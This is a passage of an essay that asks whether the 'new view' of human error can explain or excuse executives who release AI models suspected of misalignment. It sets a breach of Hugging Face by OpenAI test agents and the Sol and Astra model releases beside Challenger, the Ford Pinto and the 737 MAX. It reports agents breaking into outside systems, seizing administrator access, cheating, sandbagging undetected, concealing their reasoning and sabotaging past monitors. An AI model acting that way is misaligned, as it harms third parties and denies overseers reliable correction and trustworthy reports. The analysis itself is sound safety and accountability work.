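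The incident still makes it more likely that Sol would do serious harm if its safeguards failed, because it shows that Sol's overstepping does not always stay minor. OpenAI learned this after July 9, so the people who approved the release could not have weighed it. The incident did give OpenAI a reason to reconsider the terms on which it sold Sol, and OpenAI could fairly be criticized for ignoring that reason from July 20 onward.

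The incident casts more doubt on METR's reassurance. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that the company did not learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of how staff used models day to day, which may have worked better than its monitoring of tests. Even so, METR had reasoned that OpenAI would notice behavior worse than ordinary cheating, and in July the company was slow to notice the breach, which was much worse.

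### Criticism before and after July 16

One way to check the critics for hindsight bias is to compare what people wrote before July 16 with what they wrote afterward. Two detailed reviews of Sol date from the preview period.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, objected to OpenAI calling the rate of overstepping low. He thought that 1 task in 400 was "not that low" for such serious actions, and that the true figure was probably higher because users don't always find out what happened. He also doubted METR's reassurance, arguing that testers were catching Sol because its attempts were blatant, and that there was every reason to expect training to push models toward hiding better. He responded to the advice to supervise Sol by saying that people use such agents precisely so that they don't have to.

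Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* made the same point about supervision, adding that inexperienced users would probably not notice a mistake until it had done damage. It also cited Apollo's finding that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware of being tested, or it may have been aware without mentioning it.

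Mowshowitz nevertheless concluded that OpenAI could release every version of GPT-5.6 without delay. He judged Sol much worse at hacking than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The delay came from a US government request for a staggered release. Transformer found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so clumsily. Neither review predicted that OpenAI's own testing would harm another company, and neither mentioned the security alert at AISI, which in retrospect is the closest thing to a public warning. The section numbering in Mowshowitz's review suggests that OpenAI may have added the passage about the alert between the preview and the general release.

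People first reacted to OpenAI's admission with surprise. On July 22, Willison (2026) called the story "wild" before describing the documents that explained it. Critics began calling the failure foreseeable mostly after OpenAI's August report, which said that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* presented OpenAI's sentence as an admission that it should have spotted the problem sooner. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* went further, though the article quoted OpenAI's more careful wording. An earlier response might have stopped the break-in or only shortened it.

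| Criticism | Before July 16 | After July 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sol cheats and oversteps its instructions | OpenAI, METR and both reviewers reported it | Widely repeated |
| Users will not supervise the model as OpenAI advises | Both reviewers | Rarely mentioned in coverage of the incident |
| Monitoring may miss what matters | Mowshowitz, and METR about future models | Forlini judged the monitoring inadequate |
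| OpenAI cannot contain its models during tests | Neither reviewer | A main theme |
| OpenAI failed to act on warnings | Not public | Axios, The Next Web |

Hindsight bias explains only part of this change. The August critics had facts that nobody outside OpenAI had in June, and it is fair to ask why the company did so little about the warnings it had received. But the published evidence about Sol did not make the break-in obvious. The best advance criticism was of OpenAI's reliance on users and monitoring, and most of the people who made it did not oppose the release.

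Some of the pattern was visible in the July 9 system card. OpenAI had connected the overstepping to Sol's persistence, and AISI had seen the model leave its permitted area when given an impossible task. A reader could have combined these findings and asked what Sol would do with an impossible task and far more time. None of the reviewers quoted here asked that question, which suggests that it was much harder to think of in early July than it seems now.

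### The pause and the release of Astra

The people who approved Astra knew about the incident and changed some of their plans because of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that the company paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the incident. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls, but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set new safety requirements. It restarted the main run on August 28 and was still delaying some experiments at the time of writing.

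Despite the delay, OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. However, Axios reports that on July 19 another internal model from the same family gave itself administrator access in a separate test.

Astra could also do more damage than Sol. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework and one it had never assigned before. The rating means that, with suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Doubt about alignment that was tolerable for Sol might therefore have been too great for Astra, even if Astra were somewhat better behaved.

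OpenAI reported that Astra behaved much better than Sol. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been working on in July, and put tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would pursue them instead of its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of comparable tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a reviewing system's refusal to approve an action.

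OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, added a result from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. It also disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought better than Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

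According to Gizmodo, the system card describes this as a "substantial decrease" from previous models. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its written reasoning disproportionately.

### Better behavior or better concealment

METR warned in June that far fewer visible faults would be a reason for more concern. This closely matches the evidence on Astra, which displayed far fewer faults while becoming better at hiding its reasoning. METR wrote the warning two months before the release and before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the incident, so hindsight cannot have shaped it.

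The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often monitors catch it. In an invented example, Sol misbehaves seriously in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of them. Astra receives 40 flags, half as many. The table shows how many times Astra would have misbehaved at different detection rates.

| Share of Astra's misbehavior that the monitor catches | Actual cases | Compared with Sol |
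|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | Half as many |
| 40% | 100 | The same |
| 20% | 200 | Twice as many |

Nobody can tell from the flags which row is correct, because the share of cases the monitor catches depends on how many it missed. For Sol, OpenAI had identified misalignment by judging the model's written reasoning. If it did the same for Astra, a model that writes less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

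The result of the test with tempting targets is harder to dismiss, because the test measured what the models did, and an attempt to break into a system leaves traces whether or not the model writes about it. Hidden reasoning alone would not explain the drop from 56 percent to zero. Astra could still have behaved well because it recognized the test, or because training after the incident taught it to avoid this particular temptation.

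OpenAI also had a reason to expect the fall in Astra's faults. It said that it had changed the model's training data and graded its conduct more carefully during training. In June, Mowshowitz had proposed a related standard for how often models mention that they are being graded. He wrote that if that number dropped sharply and nobody knew why, he would assume it was a bad sign.

Astra probably does respect explicit restrictions more often than Sol, since several different tests agree on this, but testers are probably also less able to detect when it doesn't. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described these two trends together the day after the release. For an executive, the second trend weakens the evidence for the first, and this matters more as a model becomes more capable.

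OpenAI answered that the evasion appeared mostly when testers had instructed Astra to evade, and that it had seen no sign of the model hiding reasoning in ordinary text. It also gave the public version a monitoring system that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorized activity, and described this as a second layer behind alignment itself. Monitoring will be least dependable against a model that is trying to avoid it, which is the situation METR had worried about, though checks on the model's actions do not depend on what it writes.

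### Criticism, corrections and later findings

Some criticism of Astra began before its release. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts were alarmed by reports that the model repeated some of its processing internally, so that part of its reasoning never appeared in ordinary language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information, which had broken the story, of causing undue alarm. OpenAI had confirmed by September 3 that Astra was harder to monitor, but the reason was disputed.

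Other criticism concerned the published record. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported on September 4 that the company had already changed several of the benchmark results in its announcement, raising some of them. The benchmarks measured ability, not alignment, but the changes show that a company's account of a release can change within a day.

On September 9, OpenAI made the most relevant change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the change log, it revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had constructed after training, and how the test with tempting targets related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. This matters because a perfect score is weaker evidence about other situations if the model has practiced on similar ones. OpenAI also expanded its statement of the limits of the evidence. It wrote that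 the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the remaining failures, the signs that Astra recognized tests, and the weaknesses in monitoring.

On the same day, OpenAI clarified that its figures on how often Astra reasoned about being graded counted only cases where the model wrote this down. To reduce confusion, it also removed a chart comparing models. Later in September, it corrected some health scores distorted by a misconfigured test and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests.

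The correction was to OpenAI's credit, but it came six days after the public began using the model. Anyone reconstructing the decision needs the September 3 version of the card, because the clearer version shows what OpenAI was willing to say a week later. The people who approved Astra may already have understood these limits even though the public account lacked them, and internal records would show whether they did.

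Later tests have strengthened the concern about monitoring. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task the model can complete without writing out its reasoning, in terms of the time a person would need. The estimate was probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The researchers who tested Astra had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. AISI's estimate for Astra, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes. AISI had estimated 3.6 minutes for Sol and called that low figure favorable, since strong reasoning that nobody can read is harder to monitor.

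These results mean that Astra could work through a much longer problem than Sol without leaving a written trace, so its visible reasoning is a less complete record of what it is doing. They do not show that Astra uses this ability to hide anything. The people who approved the release did not have this later estimate, but they had OpenAI's own finding that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it.

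## Does the new view apply to executives as well as to front-line workers?

Researchers developed the new view mainly to defend front-line workers, such as the pilots who confused the flap and landing-gear handles. The executives who approved Astra, by contrast, could postpone the release, had experts to advise them, and had test results from their own company showing that the model was harder to monitor than the one before it.

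The local rationality principle applies to executives too, but an executive's decision can come from their goals rather than from missing knowledge. The crew near Cali did not notice that their plane was turning toward the mountains, and would have corrected it if they had. An executive may know about a fault in a product and sell it anyway because something else matters more to them. The crew's missing knowledge explains their conduct and is also a strong defense of it. An executive's priorities may explain a decision just as well, but critics can object to those priorities.

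### The case for including executives

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that researchers have often assumed, but seldom tested, that managers who cause harm have coolly worked out that the harm is worth the profit. She calls this the "amoral calculator" model. Studies of how managers handle risk have found that they look at a few key values instead of weighing every outcome, and struggle to put numbers on costs and benefits. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public organizations that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

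Managers also depend on what other people tell them. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing what happens elsewhere in it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists each see only part of the work, and summaries leave things out. NASA's space shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials relied on briefings from the same engineers whose judgments they were supposed to check. The head of an AI company who reads a two-page summary of a model's tests is in a similar position.

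Blaming executives can also repeat the mistake of the old view. An investigation that ends with "management error" stops at a person, just as one that ends with "pilot error" does. Vaughan points out that if a company punishes or replaces a manager without changing anything else, the next manager will face the same pressures. An AI company could dismiss its chief executive after a disaster and still need revenue from each model to pay for training the next one.

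### The case against

Executives create many of the pressures that make other people's mistakes likely. The airline's managers in the Dryden case were under pressure too, but they could have kept a plane with a broken power unit off that route. The captain had to work with the plane and route they had given him.

Executives also usually have more time. The Cali crew accepted a new runway within seconds, whereas a company can delay a release for a month and order another test. Executives can ask anyone in the company for advice, and they decide what information reaches them. People who approve a product also seldom face the same risk as the people who use it. A pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies with the passengers, which is one reason to believe that pilots try to avoid accidents.

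Executives can reply that investors and competitors put pressure on them, and that investors face pressures too, so the search for causes could go on forever. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) notes that every accident has an endless number of conditions without which it would not have happened, such as the injured worker having come to work that day. He recommends concentrating on the conditions that somebody could control. Executives control budgets, deadlines and staffing, so by this test they nearly always belong in the explanation. Hopkins proposes the test for preventing accidents, so it identifies where a change would help but doesn't settle how much blame anyone deserves.

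### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Its booster rockets had failed at the O-rings, the rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between their segments. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

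Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster was a mistake, not the result of amoral calculation. She had chosen the case because she expected to find misconduct. NASA earned money by carrying commercial satellites and needed frequent flights, so its managers appeared to have ignored their engineers and broken rules to stay on schedule. For a book published in 1996, she worked through interviews and a collection of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She found that the actions the presidential commission had treated as violations followed NASA's rules.

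Vaughan calls her explanation the normalization of deviance, and it starts years before the launch. Engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters in flight. When damage appeared, they treated it as an increased risk, ran tests, identified a local cause, fixed it and classified the remaining risk as acceptable. Most flights came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When new damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. She thinks a sudden change or an obvious pattern might have alarmed them, but the damage grew in small, irregular steps.

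On the night before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers hurried to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and sent charts that contained errors. NASA's managers criticized the charts more harshly than usual. Thiokol's team then left the line to talk privately, and its managers reversed the engineers' advice not to launch. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that those people expected to cancel the launch. All but one of the engineers expected more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe.

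After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with damage across all the earlier launches and found a clear relationship. Thiokol's engineers had the data to do this, but nobody had thought of it. NASA expected rigorous numbers from anyone who argued for a launch, and that night it expected the same from people who argued against one. Vaughan thinks the judgment of the experts closest to the boosters should have been enough. OpenAI made a similar demand when it let good A/B results outweigh its testers' feeling that HH was off.

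Vaughan argues that the schedule influenced people before they consciously weighed anything, by making another launch seem normal and a long halt seem extreme. Her evidence is strong because it comes largely from documents written before the disaster and contradicted what she expected to find. But showing that managers followed the rules rebuts only the charge that they secretly broke them. A manager can follow every procedure and still be wrong to dismiss a direct warning from the people who built the part.

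Vaughan also traces the causes to people above the managers in the telephone meeting. Senior NASA officials, Congress and the White House had agreed on a shuttle that would largely pay for itself, which made pressure to fly a built-in part of the program. She found no intent to do harm at that level either. She still writes that "punishment is appropriate", and objects only to relying on it alone. She proposes that regulators make top administrators match their goals to their resources, with or without proof of wrongdoing.

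In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch. Vaughan served on the investigation board, whose report echoed her findings about Challenger. At a lunch afterward, as Columbia Magazine recounts, a woman told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again." Normalization is a good explanation of why people in 1986 did not see the growing danger, but it is a weaker defense for leaders who already know how it works and do not guard against it.

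AI companies could drift in the same way if they judge each model mainly against the last one. OpenAI reported Sol's overstepping largely by comparison with GPT-5.5. Suppose each new model oversteps its instructions 20 percent more often than its predecessor. Each release would look like a small change, but after five releases the rate would be about two and a half times the original (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). An executive could prevent this by setting a limit in advance and refusing to raise it when a model exceeds it.

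### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small car introduced in 1970, became one of the best-known examples of apparent amoral calculation. Its fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind at fairly low speed. The account that most complicates this interpretation comes from Dennis Gioia, who coordinated Ford's recalls from 1973 and later became a professor of management. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Gioia (1992) describes how he twice voted against recommending a recall.

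Ford had limited the Pinto to 2,000 dollars and 2,000 pounds, and developed it in about 25 months when the industry average was 43. The company was already making the factory tools when it crash-tested 11 cars and the fuel tanks of eight ruptured. The other three had all been modified to protect the tank. One possible change would have cost 11 dollars per car. The federal standard behind the tests did not take effect until 1976, so Ford was not breaking the law.

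Gioia reports that Ford justified its decision with a cost-benefit analysis that later came out in court. The analysis covered 12.5 million cars and trucks with similar tanks, many more vehicles than the Pinto alone.

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | about $137 million |
| Deaths avoided | 180 × $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Burn injuries avoided | 180 × $67,000 | $12.1 million |
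| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 × $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | $49.5 million |

The figure of 200,000 dollars per death came from the federal road safety agency, which had approved this type of analysis. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the cost if Ford had valued a life at more than about 690,000 dollars.

Gioia was unlikely to put profit before safety. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and criticized business ethics in his MBA classes, and he told friends that he was joining Ford to change it from inside. As recall coordinator he took over about 100 active recall campaigns. He looked for faults that were frequent or had an obvious cause, and the few reports of burning Pintos met neither criterion. When he saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot, he was horrified and asked his department to review the case. The department did not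 yet know about the crash tests, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

Later the department learned of the test results and reconsidered. It compared the Pinto with competing small cars and found it, in Gioia's words, "merely the worst of a bad lot". Gioia again voted against a recall. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, after he had left and the federal agency had declared them defective.

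Gioia explains his conduct with the idea of a script, a learned routine for recognizing a familiar kind of situation and responding to it. According to the fire-science summary of Gioia's article, he argues that scripts at work usually leave out moral considerations. Gioia also challenges the assumption that people recognize a moral dilemma when they face one. Following his script, he identified recallable faults by their frequency and cause, so a rare fault that killed people did not stand out.

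The new view fits his first vote well, because he was overworked and did not have the crash-test data. It fits the second less well, because by then he had the data and time to think about them. The remaining explanation for his second vote is the department's standard, which made it hard to act on a fault that competing cars shared. That standard made sense in his office, but it left out how many people would die in Pintos and what it would cost to protect them. Someone could make the same mistake about Sol by excusing its cheating because other models cheated too. The known harm from Sol's cheating was much smaller than a fatal fire, but comparing it only with other models would be just as incomplete.

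Gioia held a fairly junior post. The people who approved the design knew about the ruptured tanks before the car went on sale, and the company itself had set the tight schedule and price limit. Their decision therefore seems to have resulted more from their priorities than from a lack of knowledge. Gioia joined Ford two years after the launch, so he could not describe their discussions firsthand.

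Even the executives in that case may have thought they were behaving normally. Vaughan quotes Frank Cullen, who led research on the case, suggesting that the decision may have seemed to them "simply good business". She also discusses executives in the electrical equipment industry who fixed prices, knew it was illegal, and still regarded it as ordinary practice. If the local rationality principle covers people who knowingly break the law, then showing that a decision made sense to an executive is not enough to tell a mistake from misconduct. An investigator also has to establish what the executive knew.

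Gioia's memory may be unreliable, since he published his account nearly two decades after the events. He writes that he doesn't remember the oil crisis overtly influencing him, although a recall would have hurt one of the few Ford cars suited to the crisis. He taught the case for several years believing that he had made the right decision, then concluded that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. Hindsight may have affected his change of mind, but the criticism of his second vote does not depend on hindsight, because he had the crash-test data when he cast it.

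### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, then did so again seconds after stopping. Boeing had not described MCAS by name in its manuals or training, so the pilots in the first crash did not know it existed.

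Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, defend the pilots as the new view would suggest. They criticize analysts who find, in hindsight, a way the crews could have escaped, because those analysts have time and information that the crews lacked. They are much harder on Boeing, noting that people had been warning for more than 70 years about automation that acts on a false picture of the world, that similar accidents had already happened, and that engineers had developed better ways to design such systems. "It should not take 346 lives", they write, for engineers and their managers to understand the problem.

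Boeing also had more specific warnings. In 2015 an employee who checked designs on the regulator's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern. Dekker and Woods add that Boeing was trying to keep MCAS from needing extra safety tests. In *Repentance as Rebuke*, Dekker, Layson and Woods (2022) explain that Boeing did this so it could sell the plane as similar enough to earlier 737s that pilots would not need additional training.

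Dekker and Woods write that organizational and financial pressures easily overwhelmed Boeing's engineers. In the earlier article, Dekker and colleagues report that one engineer was doing work that 20 had done on part of a similar project. From 2014 the company also tied much of its executives' long-term pay to its shareholder returns relative to 24 other companies. Dekker and colleagues cite a study that associated stock options for chief executives with more product safety problems.

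Boeing's leaders had chosen many of these conditions. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) quotes Harry Stonecipher, a former head of the company, saying that changing its culture "was the intent, so it's run like a business". He also called Boeing a great engineering firm, and an executive can want tighter control of costs without wanting an unsafe plane. *Learning from Ethical Leadership Failures at Boeing* (Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School) attributes the executives' conduct to ordinary psychological processes, including "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing the moral side of a business decision. An interviewee in *Aerospace America* saw no evidence that the company was indifferent to safety, and called the crashes a complex failure without a single cause.

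These explanations are compatible with what Dekker and Woods write, but their criticism of management goes beyond local rationality. Dekker's 2002 article warned against explaining decisions by what people could have done, yet in 2024 he and Woods say what Boeing's engineers and managers could have learned from existing research. The two positions are consistent if Dekker and Woods are both explaining the decision and evaluating it against a professional standard from engineering. An investigator who used only the local rationality principle would have no grounds for the criticism.

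The case also shows that executives can be partly responsible for their own ignorance. Keeping MCAS out of the more demanding safety review made it less likely that anyone at Boeing would discover how dangerous it was. The same applies to an AI company that releases a model without testing for a fault it has reason to expect. The people who approved HH didn't have the evidence a sycophancy test would have given them, but the company was responsible for choosing which tests to run.

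### Critics of the new view

Critics of the new view object to different things. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, traces the view to work by Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods in the 1980s and 1990s. Dekker translated their ideas into the "new view" in the early 2000s and soon became more radical than they were. Le Coze distinguishes three versions in Dekker's own writing, which he calls eclectic. Dekker's 2002 article on accident reconstruction gave investigators a method for understanding decisions. Twenty years later, his article with colleagues on the MAX criticized deregulation and the pursuit of shareholder returns, so an objection to one article may not apply to the other.

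Dominic Cooper's main objection to the new view is its lack of evidence. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) groups several recent approaches to workplace safety under the name "New-View", describes their main claims as untested propositions, and finds no peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce injuries. Cooper mostly discusses programs for running a workplace, so his criticism does not refute the older finding that changing a cockpit's levers changes pilots' errors. But it applies to any claim that companies become safer when investigators treat their executives with the same understanding as pilots, which nobody has tested at AI companies either.

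Cooper also says these approaches reject the idea that people can be a problem in safety. That position would be hard to defend when applied to executives, because a person with enough power can make a whole organization more dangerous. Dekker and Woods evidently do not believe it in that form, given how they write about Boeing's engineering management.

In *Safety III*, the engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) criticizes Hollnagel, whose "Safety-II" program asks companies to study why work usually goes well. She argues that he misrepresents the approach he wants to replace, and writes that in 40 years she has not come across an industry that approaches safety in the way he describes as traditional. The same objection could also be raised against Dekker's "old view", but the review by Read and colleagues found that this view does exist in practice. Leveson also argues that safety has to be built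 into a system as a whole and cannot depend mainly on how its operators behave. This supports looking closely at executives, who decide how much a company will spend on the system.

Hopkins also objects to Dekker's treatment of the psychologist James Reason. In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, a company's defenses are like slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Dekker treats the model as part of the old view, but Hopkins points out that it traces front-line workers' errors back to the organization. It also allows for accidents to which front-line workers contributed nothing, and Hopkins gives both shuttle disasters as examples. Investigators could therefore examine managers' part in an accident without adopting Dekker's version of the new view.

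Hopkins also argues that hindsight, though it distorts judgments of blame, is a virtue when the aim is prevention, because investigators can see things that the participants could not. This is a useful reply to anyone who dismisses all criticism of executives as hindsight bias. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in could properly use hindsight to decide which alerts should stop future tests, even if the staff on duty in June had good reasons to continue.

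The distinction is less clear than Hopkins suggests, because hindsight can also lead investigators to the wrong remedy. In the invented example of 100 releases, someone who studied only the three disasters would probably recommend stopping the release after every worried memo. Someone who also knew about the 27 worried memos that weren't followed by disaster might look for a better test instead.

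### Which release decisions the view fits

Unlike a pilot's mistake, most decisions to release an AI model are deliberate, documented and repeated, and executives often make them after warnings. The three cases show that each of these features can fit the new view or be hard to reconcile with it.

| Feature | The view fits when | The view is strained when |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | People treat release as the default and hardly consider waiting | They discuss a delay as a real option and reject it |
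| Documented | Records show what seemed normal at the time | Records show that the people deciding had read about the fault |
| Repeated | Small steps gradually change what seems acceptable | An earlier failure has already exposed the pattern |
| Taken after warnings | The warning was vague or never reached the people deciding | It was specific, reached them and was cheap to check |

Executives' deliberation is a smaller problem for the new view than it may seem, because a group can discuss a decision at length without questioning how it has framed the choice. For example, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, and OpenAI's testers had to justify holding back HH. But executives usually decide how the choice is framed, and they can change that before the next meeting.

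Records help investigators apply the new view. Vaughan used NASA's documents to correct a commission's misunderstanding of the agency's procedures. Records can also undermine a claim of ignorance, as the Pinto's crash tests did. But the people who make a decision may not know what their company has recorded. The May and June warnings at OpenAI, for instance, may never have reached the people who approved Sol.

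The new view fits repeated decisions best, because normalization works by repetition. It explains less after a serious failure, when people have a strong reason to question what they had been accepting. The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI such a reason before it released Astra, and the company changed some of its plans.

The new view is hardest to apply when executives were warned, though a lot depends on what the warning said. Thiokol's engineers gave a definite temperature but supported it with faulty charts. The question about MCAS in 2015 was precise and had a standard engineering answer, a second sensor. "It feels off" is a much weaker warning than either. A warning that a model has deceived its testers would be closer to the question about MCAS if executives could order a test to settle it.

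Often no such test exists for a model suspected of being misaligned. The executives then have incomplete knowledge, as the new view assumes, but unlike the crew near Cali, they know it is incomplete. OpenAI had itself reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. To explain why the company went ahead, an investigator would have to explain why the people in charge accepted that uncertainty. Much of the explanation would concern what they hoped to gain from the release and who would be harmed if they were wrong.

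## Does explaining a decision to release also excuse it?

Executives who release a model they suspect is misaligned may be able to explain their choice in detail. People can accept the explanation and still disagree about whether the executives did wrong and, if so, how much blame they deserve. Writers on "just culture" have tried to work out which actions deserve blame. A just culture protects people who make honest mistakes, so that they report them, but still holds people to account for reckless conduct. Most of these writers had nurses and pilots in mind, so their tests for blame may not suit executives' decisions.

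### Explanation, justification and excuse

In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) distinguishes justifying an action from excusing it. People who justify an action admit that they did it but argue that it was right, sensible or at least permissible. People who excuse an action admit that it was bad but deny that they are fully responsible for it. In Austin's example, someone who drops a tea tray can justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

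An explanation may neither justify nor excuse an act. Someone might drop a tray to annoy the host, which would explain the crash without defending it. Suppose a company releases a coding model that its testers have seen delete files. An executive who says that users had backups and gained far more than they lost is justifying the release. One who says the testers' report never arrived is offering an excuse. One who says revenue was short that quarter has explained the decision but not yet defended it.

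The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, argues that justifications and excuses both explain conduct by giving reasons. People who justify an act claim they had adequate reasons for it, while people who excuse one concede they did not but can still claim good reasons for something that led to it, such as a mistaken belief. A traveler who took a stranger's suitcase had no right to it, but if it looked exactly like hers and was where she had left her own, she had good reason to think it was hers.

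To excuse a decision as well as explain it, an investigator has to show that the person had good grounds for what they believed, or had little real choice. An act can be locally rational without meeting either standard, as when a mechanic leaves off safety caps to get home early.

Austin adds that few excuses clear people completely. Someone who pleads clumsiness after breaking a dish has admitted to being clumsy. People also accept fewer excuses as the stakes rise. He writes that you can plead that you trod on a snail inadvertently, but not on a baby, because you should have been looking. An executive could perhaps plead inadvertence for overlooking a fault in a model that suggests recipes. The same plea would be much weaker for a model that can break into well-defended computers.

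Austin also warns that people often lose track of which act they are excusing. He discusses Finney, an asylum attendant tried in 1874 for scalding a patient to death in the bath. Finney had asked the patient to get out, and a new colleague distracted him with a question. Finney then turned the wrong tap because he thought the bath was empty. The court acquitted him. Austin praises Finney for describing each act and mistake separately, and an AI company's executives would need to do the same. "We did not know the model would do this" may excuse them for the harm without excusing an earlier decision to cut the testing short.

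### Why explanations sound like excuses

Critics often accuse people who explain wrongdoing of excusing it. In 1999 the psychologists Arthur Miller, Amy Gordon and Amy Buddie examined the research on this charge and concluded that explaining a harmful act can make people more condoning toward whoever committed it. First reactions are largely automatic and tend to be harsher, because people readily attribute behavior to character. Miller and colleagues also expected explanations based on a person's situation to seem more condoning than those based on character.

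Investigators who take the new view mostly give situational explanations, which readers may mistake for excuses. Sometimes it is fairer to judge people less harshly after hearing the explanation. People who learned that the flap and landing-gear handles felt the same had good reason to stop blaming pilots for confusing them. But readers may also judge an executive less harshly after learning about the executive's deadlines, rivals and sleepless nights, although none of these facts shows that the decision was reasonable. Investigators could reduce the confusion by saying whether each fact concerns what the executive could have known, what choices were open, or only what the executive wanted.

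### Who draws the line

Dekker does not propose to abolish accountability. In *Just culture* (2008), he objects to guidance that tells organizations to draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. He argues that people decide afterward whether an act was blameworthy, using some standards and some descriptions of the event rather than others, and that investigators do not find blameworthiness in the act itself. He therefore thinks who draws the line matters more than where it goes.

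Dekker's main example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or just after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker points out that the hospital lacked quality controls and that the surgeon testified he had only medical students to help him, not regular junior staff. An investigator could also ask how the country prepares surgeons who arrive from abroad, or why surgeons do not have their skills checked every six months as pilots do. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and punishing the surgeon would not bring about the others.

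Everyone who might draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct has drawbacks. Courts look impartial, but people who fear prosecution stop sharing information. Prosecutors who work inside a regulator understand the industry, but the regulator may want to hide its own part in the accident. A professional board may sacrifice one member to protect the profession's reputation. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker* (2013), an interview on a US government website about patient safety, Dekker recommends that the people deciding come from different levels of the hierarchy, and include an operating-room nurse, for example, when the case concerns a surgeon. He cites research by Terry von Thaden that found that doctors typically considered the outcomes of just-culture procedures fair, while nurses typically considered them unfair.

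Testers at an AI company are in a similar position to the nurses. If only senior managers review a release, the review will probably seem fairer to them than to the testers whose warnings they overruled. People outside the company would also need a say, because a bad release could hurt many people who do not work there.

Dekker separates blame from accountability. Someone can be accountable by accepting punishment, which looks backward, or by explaining what happened and taking responsibility for putting it right, which looks forward. He prefers the forward-looking kind, and told PSNet that punishing individuals should be an absolute last resort.

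Dekker is right that people have to judge whether an act deserves blame, but some judgments are better than others, just as a doctor's diagnosis is a judgment and can be mistaken. If blame depended only on how people described the event, powerful people could escape it by controlling the description. Dekker fears something similar, that hospital managers will use just-culture procedures to protect their own interests. So his argument is a good reason to choose judges carefully, but not to stop judging executives.

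### Reason's questions

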